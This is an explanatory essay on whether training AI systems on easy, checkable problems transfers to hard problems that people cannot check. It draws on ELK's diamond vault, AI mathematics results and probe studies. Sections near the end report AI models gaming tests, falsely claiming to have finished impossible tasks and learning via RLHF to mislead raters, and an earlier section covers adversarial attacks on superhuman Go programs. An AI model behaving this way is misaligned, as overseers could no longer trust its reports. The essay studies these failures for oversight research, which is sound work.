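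Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because they served that end. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception instead of making reproduction their overriding goal. He argues that training could similarly produce good behaviour in a weak system without giving it aims that would keep a much more capable one behaving well.

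This means that easy-to-hard generalization requires more than solving harder problems. A model might learn from easy problems both to solve mathematics and to report its answers honestly, but keep only the mathematical skill after a large jump in ability. The experiments on puzzles and equations can't test this, because they measure only whether the answer is right. The Manufactoria puzzle results show that an ability can appear abruptly, but they cover one narrow skill and provide no evidence about a model's aims.

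Soares reports the objection, from people who expect slightly weaker systems to come first, that this would stop any single system from getting far ahead. He answers that humans did get far ahead of other animals, abruptly surpassing them with machines in areas such as speed and altitude. The usual replies are that natural selection was a crude designer, that humans were not such a break from earlier trends, or that their advantage came from culture, which would already be available to AI systems. Soares does not try to rebut these replies, and he accepts that people can foresee problems and adjust how they train AI systems, which natural selection could not do.

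He also accepts that his prediction is hard to test in advance. A better theory of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn. But he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. The sceptics have a similar difficulty with new ideas.

### Can anyone identify a new idea in advance?

Sun, Hu and colleagues tried to design test problems on which the familiar method would fail or become impractically long. In one of their seven transformative categories, training raised accuracy by 10 points, which looked like a success. When they read the model's solutions, they found that it was still using the familiar method, which happened to work on some simpler versions. They had classed those problems as needing a new idea, and discovered their mistake only after the model had solved them.

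Another of their problems shows how easily this can happen. The task is to count the five-letter strings that can be made from the letters a, b and c, with only four of each available. The method in the training problems is to work through the cases, first strings with no c, then strings with one c, and so on. A quicker way is to count all 3⁵ = 243 strings and subtract the three that use the same letter five times, which leaves 240. Either method works for five letters. For 50 letters, with 49 of each available, working through the cases by hand would be very tedious, so the shortcut starts to look necessary, but a program could still work through them. Whether the problem needs a new idea therefore depends on its size and on the tools available.

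The answer also depends on what the model has already seen. The practice equations didn't involve replacing x with t − 2/t, but algebra textbooks use a very similar substitution to solve cubic equations. The language for the Manufactoria puzzles was new, but programs that recognise patterns are a standard topic in computer science. The model's failure before training doesn't prove it had no suitable method. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and failed every time, its true success rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,000.

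For problems that people have solved, researchers can choose a method in advance and test whether a model finds it without having seen it in training. They can try to keep the method out of the training data by, for example, using only text up to a fixed date. This test isn't possible for an unsolved problem, because nobody knows which ideas the solution needs. If a model solved the Riemann hypothesis, sceptics could say that the proof combined known methods, and if it failed, they could say that the missing idea was new. Used this way, the distinction is compatible with either result, so it can't predict whether the model will succeed.

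This means that sceptics can't use it to show that models *will* fail on the hardest problems. They can still object to using success on longer versions of familiar problems as evidence that models will succeed, and they don't need to know whether the Riemann hypothesis requires a new idea to make that objection. Anyone who extends the trend to the Riemann hypothesis has to assume either that it requires no new idea or that models can find such ideas, and the transformative tests so far give little support for the second assumption.

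## What has happened in fields where machines already exceed people?

Chess and Go programs have been stronger than any person for years, and in 2026 AI models began to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their success seems to support extrapolating easy-to-hard results beyond human ability, although easy-to-hard generalization is only one way to exceed it. If a rule or a computer program can judge work at any level, developers can train a system directly on hard problems, and nothing has to transfer from easy ones. The evidence each case provides therefore depends on what the system trained on and where the correct answers came from.

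### Learning from the result of the game

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, without human supervision. The rules of each game determined who had won, and they do this as reliably for players stronger than any human as for beginners. AlphaZero's opponent improved as it did, so it always practised at its current level. Because there was almost no difficulty gap to cross, AlphaZero is a poor example of transfer from easy labels. It is more like Lee and colleagues' maze experiment, where a program checked every path before the model trained on it.

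AlphaZero had no answer key for individual moves, because one exists only for endings with so few pieces that databases record perfect play. It learned from game results alone to judge positions well enough to beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining far fewer of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. An exact signal at the end of a task can therefore teach a system to judge the intermediate steps well, even where people can't supply that judgment.

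A chess model that learned from people is a closer parallel to easy-to-hard training. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on records of human games. The training rewarded the model for imitating the players, including their mistakes, rather than for winning. It still sometimes played better than every player in its training data.

The researchers attribute this to sampling at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model chooses something other than its most likely answer. At temperature T, a move's probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly between three different mistakes. A model that imitates them perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes it choose the most popular move more often, which here is the best one.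 If the other 60% all make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model choose that mistake more often.

| Temperature | Best move chosen when the mistakes differ | Best move chosen when everyone errs in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Low-temperature sampling works like a vote among the players a model learned from, and it has the same weakness as a vote among models. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can make the model play better than those players, and their experiments support this explanation. But this averaging mostly helps the model choose between moves that people already play, so it gives little reason to expect moves that none of them would consider.

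The experiment also differs from easy-to-hard training because the model learned from flawed play in whatever positions the players reached, not from correct answers to easy positions. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, they found no gain on the hardest puzzles. The model trained on flawed play also surpassed only the players in its training data, who were much weaker than the best players in the world.

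### Superhuman on average

A program can be far stronger than people in ordinary play and still have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings that make it superhuman. They won by leading KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well, and the same approach worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

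Human experts could also learn the attack, and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without help from a computer. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness.

KataGo had this weakness even though it trained on an exact win signal. This is probably because a program playing against itself rarely reaches the positions the attackers aimed for, so it gets little practice in them. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization mostly report average accuracy, which could hide a similar weakness. A model might do well on hard problems overall but fail badly on a type that its easy training problems never resembled. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness because the final score showed every loss. If people couldn't tell a win from a loss, they could have watched the same games and still thought KataGo was unbeatable.

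People can sometimes get closer to a superhuman program's level by learning from it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero and chose positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and became better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that no human player had but that people can learn.

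This result suggests that people can learn some of the concepts they would need to judge superhuman work, which may shift the boundary between problems they can check and problems they can't. But the experiment had only four participants, all among the world's best players. It could also test only concepts that the researchers managed to extract and illustrate, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would remain out of reach.

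### From solved problems to open ones

Mathematics is a better test of the rival claims than chess, because its problems vary widely and models use what they have learned from human writing to solve them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on both solved and unsolved mathematical problems.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's main mathematics benchmark, consists of problems whose answers are already known to their writers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's new flagship model. QbitAI puts the score at 97.6%, or 42 of 43 problems, and reports that Astra later solved the one problem that no AI model had solved. Epoch then declared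 the tier saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch replaced the 50 launch problems with a corrected set of 43. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even specialists evidently find it hard to produce reliable ground truth at this level. But the rise from 5% to 98% is far too large for the corrections to explain, and it brought models to the limit of what people had already solved.

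To go past that edge, Epoch needed problems nobody had solved and a way to grade the answers. It used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms, so people can rely on an accepted proof without understanding it. They still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove.

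*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the resulting test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. He looked for the hardest and most interesting, and included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture.

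Choosing the problems this carefully matters because a problem listed as "open" may already be solved, or may not be hard. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Bloom explained that his website listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution. AI models did later solve some Erdős problems, but many of these were obscure and required only straightforward changes to well-known methods.

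Epoch gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved three more.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
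|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
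| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two subsets have the same sum. Doubling each time produces such a set, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ for large sets. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. Its proof doesn't show how large the set has to be, so nobody could have confirmed the result by adding up the numbers in an example.

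Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt but failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the others, so success evidently depended much more on the problem than on luck. Bloom had tried to pick only difficult problems, yet Astra solved one of them for $47. As with school science questions, human judgments of difficulty were a poor guide to what was hard for the model.

These scores may understate the model's mathematical ability, because it had to write its proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines derived a known theorem that Lean's library didn't yet include.

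According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI models had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 open problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI earlier that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Some of these only partly solve the problem.

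*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) sorted the claims in the first days after the release. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 156 problems (42%) had complete Lean proofs. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that paper. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others, fixing proofs, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI found these problems in its own audit. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative acknowledged that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

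Press reports differ on whether anyone outside the company had vouched for the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes them as confirmed by OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians. International Business Times reports that the group said the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the findings. Even if the group advised OpenAI on how to publish the proofs, that would not mean it had checked them.

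A machine-checked proof provides more certainty, but only about the exact statement in the code. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This missing confirmation matters more for some results than for others.

In one of the most striking results, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Under the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven, all the zeros still in question have a real part of exactly 1/2. The formal statement of the model's result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended claim. Someone outside OpenAI has also successfully rerun the check.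 This is good evidence that a model proved something nobody had been able to prove.

The zeta result is weaker evidence about what a model can do unaided. OpenAI says that most of the results followed a fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The zeta result was an exception, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and a person edited the paper to make it easier to read.

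Other checks have found differences between the code and the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. If so, the result stands, but the proof in the paper has still not been verified.

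In November, OpenAI published a proof that multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n^2.25 operations, and that no method can do better. Mathematicians had hoped to get arbitrarily close to n². *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the computer-checked Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, while the paper's claim also covers methods that do. A reader who knew only that the result had a Lean proof could easily think it covered the whole claim.

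The result with the strongest independent checking so far may be VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined mathematical expressions cannot be computed efficiently. OpenAI and Anthropic reached it separately and both published proofs on 23 November. Three independently written proof checkers accepted Anthropic's proof. There was still no public record of a full review by human mathematicians, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Because the checkers had already gone through the steps, such a review would mainly confirm that the formal statement is the right one and explain why it is true.

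At the other extreme, outsiders can't examine OpenAI's late-October claim that a model proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

### What a proof checker contributes

The machine-checked results do count against one form of the sceptics' argument, which holds that models can't go beyond the limit of human problem-solving. Whatever transfer or training produced their abilities, the models solved problems that mathematicians had not.

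These results are weaker evidence that models can find ideas unlike any they have seen. Adamczewski and Bloom expected that solving one of their 68 problems would probably require important new ideas, but they warn that even famous problems can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to tell whether a solution contains new ideas. After OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August 2026, specialists told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones built on recent ideas from the mathematical literature without properly citing them. Unsolved problems are also not always far beyond human ability. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result on the Unique Games Conjecture, a major question in computer science, amid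 rumours that an AI model had proved it.

None of these results measures easy-to-hard generalization. A proof checker can grade a model's work during training as well as afterwards, so the developers could have trained on problems as hard as the test problems. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an earlier OpenAI system trained in roughly this way. The researchers collected mathematical statements of varying difficulty, without proofs, and made sure the hardest resembled the problems in the final test. The model searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and the researchers added the successful ones to its training data. After eight rounds, it solved 41.2% of a set of competition-style problems, compared with 29.3% for the previous best system.

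That system moved from easier problems to harder ones, but it never had to rely only on labels from easier problems, because each proof of a harder statement gave it a correct label at the new level. Like AlphaZero, it could keep improving without anyone telling it how to solve the next problem.

OpenAI hasn't published enough about its recent models for outsiders to know how closely their training followed this pattern. With the 722 manuscripts, it released computing estimates, the number of problems attempted and abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. It didn't say how hard the training problems were, so nobody outside the company can work out the gap in difficulty between those problems and the ones the model solved. The published results are consistent with the model having generalized from much easier problems, practised on research-level ones with Lean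 checking its proofs, or combined ideas from papers in its pretraining data.

Independent tests could narrow this down if others had access to the model. According to Engadget, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about solving problems with a single agent in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate them. He is questioning how the model found the proofs. Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but not how much help the model had or what it had trained on.

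Even full disclosure would leave a larger gap in the evidence, because in all the strongest cases a rule or a program could recognise success. Solutions could therefore be checked even when people could not have found them. A model whose work nobody can reliably judge would get no such signal, during training or afterwards.

The manuscripts without Lean proofs come closest to that situation. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the OpenAI model's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Experts may eventually work through such a paper, or someone may translate it into Lean, so it isn't strictly beyond human checking. Until then, readers have little evidence that it is correct except the model's own argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a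 day, but nobody has checked the others thoroughly enough to say how many are wrong.

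## Could training on checkable problems teach what convinces people instead of what is true?

A reader who can't fully follow an AI-written proof may still be convinced by it. Training on easy problems could teach a model to give the answer a careful person would accept instead of the true answer. As with Anthropic's two reward signals, we can't tell from the labels which rule the model has learned, because both give the same answer on every problem that people label correctly.

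| Problem | True answer | Answer a careful person might accept | Who can label it reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 102 | Almost anyone |
| Is 91 a prime number? | No | No | Anyone who tries dividing it by 7 |
| One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? | About 2% | 95% | A statistician |
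| Is this million-line program safe to run? (It has a flaw that no reviewer can find.) | No | Yes | Nobody |

Of every 1,000 people in the disease problem, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so only about one in 51 positive results is a real case. People often answer 95% because they overlook how rare the disease is.

If the training set contains only the two arithmetic problems, each rule gets both right. If the developers then add the disease problem and ordinary annotators label it 95%, the rule "give the true answer" matches two labels out of three, while "give the answer a careful person would accept" matches all three, so training favours the wrong rule. A statistician's label would reverse that result. But "give the answer a statistician would accept" would also match all three labels and still fail on the program.

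A sound proof checker removes much of the problem, so the argument matters most where people's judgments provide the labels.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of the argument is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show under each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

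The system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal processing to predict the video correctly in those cases. Christiano and colleagues want to add a component, the *reporter*, that reads this processing and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Their starting proposal is easy-to-hard training. People would label only simple scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and the reporter would have to generalize to plans that people can't follow.

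Two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. A *direct translator* converts what the system represents about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. When a plan loses the diamond but makes the video show it in place, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

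Christiano and colleagues think training could plausibly produce the direct translator, and they don't claim that the human simulator is more likely. In their method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case in which it fails. A single such case is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a strategy that works however capable the system becomes. Their argument is therefore good evidence that easy labels don't guarantee honest answers to hard questions, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is.

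They also consider ways to get better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the results. This would catch a reporter that copies what an observer believes, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. The second kind of reporter would still miss an attack based on physics unknown to people.

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. But training a neural network to predict well may take much less computation than producing an explanation people can understand, so the network could still rely on physics that people don't know. In the most ambitious proposal, people would adopt the model of the world that predicts best. That model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, and then people would not know how to use it to answer the question. Better labels let people supervise harder problems, but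 in each case Christiano and colleagues found a reporter that fits the new labels and still fails on problems those labels don't cover.

### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator only if they follow a pattern. If annotators mislabel one problem in ten through random slips, no simple rule predicts the slips, so the true answer remains the best predictor of the labels. But if a misconception leads them to mislabel every problem about rare diseases, a model can match more labels by learning that misconception. Burns and colleagues note that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the particular example, which makes them much harder to deal with than evenly spread noise.

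"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warns that a strong model could simply learn to imitate its weak supervisor, errors included, because ordinary training rewards that. A perfect imitator would recover none of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own potential. But on language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to encourage confident predictions.

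However, people may be easier to imitate than GPT-2. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models may never have learned the features needed to imitate a weak model, whereas a superhuman model will probably represent human behaviour very well. They call this difference *imitation saliency*. Imitation may therefore have been easier to avoid in their experiments than it will be when people supervise.

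Easy-to-hard training removes much of the incentive to imitate people, because it leaves out the problems on which they make predictable mistakes. But correct labels on easy problems don't penalise imitation, since a model that copies a reliable annotator is also right. So something other than the labels determines whether the model learns to give the correct answer or the answer an annotator would give.

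### When truth is the simpler rule

Whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator may depend on which is simpler. Developers can favour simple rules by, for example, stopping training early or penalising large weights. A direct translator only has to connect each human concept to something the model already represents, while a human simulator needs a model of what a person notices and believes and how they draw conclusions. If the translator is simpler as a result, training that favours simplicity would produce it.

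The translator's complexity depends on how differently the AI system represents the world. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room, which is easy for a system that represents ordinary objects, harder for one that represents molecules and harder still for one that represents only physical fields. If each layer added 30 units of complexity, the translator's total would reach 130 after four layers, while the simulator's would stay at 100.

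Language models may also learn much of how to simulate a human judge during pretraining, which rewards them for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Truth is therefore most likely to be the simpler rule when the model's concepts are close to ours and it would have to learn to simulate a human judge from scratch. Today's language models may meet the first condition but are unlikely to meet the second.

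Preferring faster models could favour truthful answers even if preferring simpler ones doesn't. The system has already worked out where the diamond is, so a translator might only have to look up the answer, while a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. The translator is faster only if that reasoning takes a lot of computation to simulate on the training problems. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of problems would ensure this, and they leave it for further research.

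Other penalties have clearer counterexamples. One idea was to reward a reporter for using only the early stages of the system's predictions, on the assumption that the system must represent the theft before it can predict what the camera shows. But a robber might tamper with the camera before stealing the diamond, which would determine what the person will believe before the theft happens. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

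Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on number comparisons, and it could then tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. This is some evidence that training on checkable problems can teach what is true. But a security expert would also recognise the malicious commands, so the probe could instead have learned what convinces people. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need problems where the true answer differs from the one that convinces people.

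### A professor who guesses

Canavan and colleagues built several sets of such problems. For a mathematics problem with one right and one wrong solution, for example, they gave the model the claim that the first solution is better, once followed by "True" and once by "False", and recorded its internal activity at the final word. Their probe turns the difference between the two recordings into a truth score.

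The character was a professor, whose agreement did much more damage than punctuation or tense. In each problem, the user was unsure but reported the professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random.

The professor test comes closest to separating what is true from what people endorse. The task was to identify the better solution, and a good judge could have checked the working, although it is reasonable for a model to give some weight to a professor's opinion, since real professors are usually right about school mathematics. The probe could not have learned deference from its training labels, which involved no professors. Apparently, a direction that separates true number comparisons from false ones also responds to endorsement. In preliminary tests, training on additional sets of simple true and false statements gave similar results, so more easy data of the same kind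 didn't solve the problem.

In the test on political statements, only a technique that combined the scores of many probes avoided sorting the statements by their politics when asked about factual correctness. That technique failed a similar test on comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the technique's answers matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for explicitness, or better. Only a method that repeatedly prompted the model with its own earlier answers avoided this.

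Earlier research had found the same weakness in methods that use no labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the conditions that one leading method uses to search for knowledge. In its experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent. Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that a narrow set of easy labels only partly solves the problem of identifying the right feature.

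### Claims with no settled answer

Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, correct solutions would get high truth scores, wrong solutions low ones, and political opinions something in between. The researchers measured this with a ratio:

relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²]

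M is the mathematics scores and P is the political ones. Var is the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, and μ is their average. Suppose half the mathematics solutions score +1 and half score −1, so their variance is 1. If every political opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions also split evenly between +1 and −1, relative confidence is 50%, which means the model is as confident about politics as about mathematics.

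Some techniques ranked correct solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but every easy-to-hard and unsupervised technique scored below 60% on relative confidence. If the two averages are equal, a score below 60% means the political scores spread more than four-fifths as widely as the mathematics scores.

Some of the unsupervised techniques scored badly because they had learned to tell mathematics from politics. Others treated opinions as facts. Canavan and colleagues report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that one prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained on the right labels, with opinions marked as halfway between true and false, did much better. So the model's internal activity contained the information needed to treat opinions differently from facts, but the techniques without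 those labels didn't use it.

This matters for problems that people can't check, because nobody can tell in advance which ones the model can answer. If a technique gives confident scores whether or not the model can answer, people have no warning about which answers to distrust.

It is less clear how far these failures extend to current models. The experiments used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested only prompts and linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. They did not test fine-tuning. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, whereas a modern reasoning model could work through the school mathematics and find that the professor was wrong. A real developer would also use a much wider range of easy problems than number comparisons.

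Easy labels had one clear advantage in these tests. When 99% or 100% of the example commands were safe, as might happen in practice, no other technique exceeded 75% at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. The number-comparison probe still reached 87% on the larger model because it didn't use those examples. The experiments are good evidence that a probe trained on easy labels can learn the wrong feature, but weak evidence about how often a well-trained reasoning model would.

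### When ratings improve and accuracy doesn't

Developers have long trained chatbots on human ratings, including ratings of answers that people can't judge reliably. Suppose raters accept every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time gets approval on 65% of its answers. It could raise this to 80% by becoming right about 71% of the time. Or it could stay right half the time and make its wrong answers convincing enough that raters accept 60% of them. Developers can't tell from the ratings alone which of these changes happened.

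Canavan and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's ratings, can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen later led the study of guessing bloggers' gender, in which human labels also failed to bring out everything the model could do.

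The 2024 result used older models, but researchers still find persuasive errors in newer ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and models that oversell incomplete work. They explain that such errors may become harder to find because training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves mostly the ones they miss.

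This evidence bears on easy-to-hard training only indirectly. The misleading answers came from rewarding models on questions that raters got wrong, and easy-to-hard training tries to leave those questions out. The evidence supports the claim that models can learn what convinces people when that earns more reward than the truth, but it doesn't show what they learn when both earn the same reward.

### Tasks that cannot be completed

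Developers now test models on tasks that have no honest solution, such as a programming problem whose tests contradict its instructions. On an ordinary programming problem, solving the task and passing the tests usually go together. On an impossible one, a model can pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected outputs. The tests here take the place of the careful person in the two-rules argument.

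Bowkis and colleagues take their figures from the developers' 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first counts attempts to cheat and the second counts false reports.

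Anthropic's test also measured what happened when the prompt told the model not to cheat.

| Model | Cheating by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

These models cheat less often than a model that aimed only to pass the tests, which would cheat almost every time, but more often than one that aimed only to solve the task, which would never cheat. The effect of the instruction suggests that Opus 4.7 can often tell cheating from honest work, so its default behaviour depends at least partly on which rule it follows rather than on what it knows. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model, so the smaller differences may be noise.

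Such instructions don't always help. *Reward Hacking* reports results for impossible tasks in which a model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Claude Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with an instruction not to cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction, 31.6% of the time compared with 24%.

In OpenAI's case, the outside evaluator Apollo Research ran the test, and the rate of false claims rose from 7% for GPT-5.4 to 29% for GPT-5.5. More capable models evidently don't become more honest about failure by default. Faults other than lying about success can also get worse in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming work.

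Models also differ in how often they guess when they don't know. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it didn't get fully right, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the rest of those questions, the models abstained or were partly right. Differences this large between leading models suggest that confident wrong answers depend heavily on how developers train the models, and aren't unavoidable when a model reaches the limits of its knowledge.

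These tests show that models with extensive training can still present a result that looks successful instead of admitting failure, but they don't show that training on easy problems caused the cheating or the false claims. Bowkis and colleagues observe that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. The evaluators caught this behaviour because they had made the tasks impossible themselves. A mathematician who gives a model an open conjecture doesn't know whether the model can prove it, and would have to check the work to tell a false claim of success from a true one.

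## Does transfer reach research and strategy, where no agreed test of success exists?

In Leike's terms, proving a theorem is a *crisp* task, because it has a clear test of success on which experts agree. Someone who asks a model which of three research programmes to fund is giving it a *fuzzy* task, which lacks clear criteria for success, and competent judges may still disagree about the answer years later.

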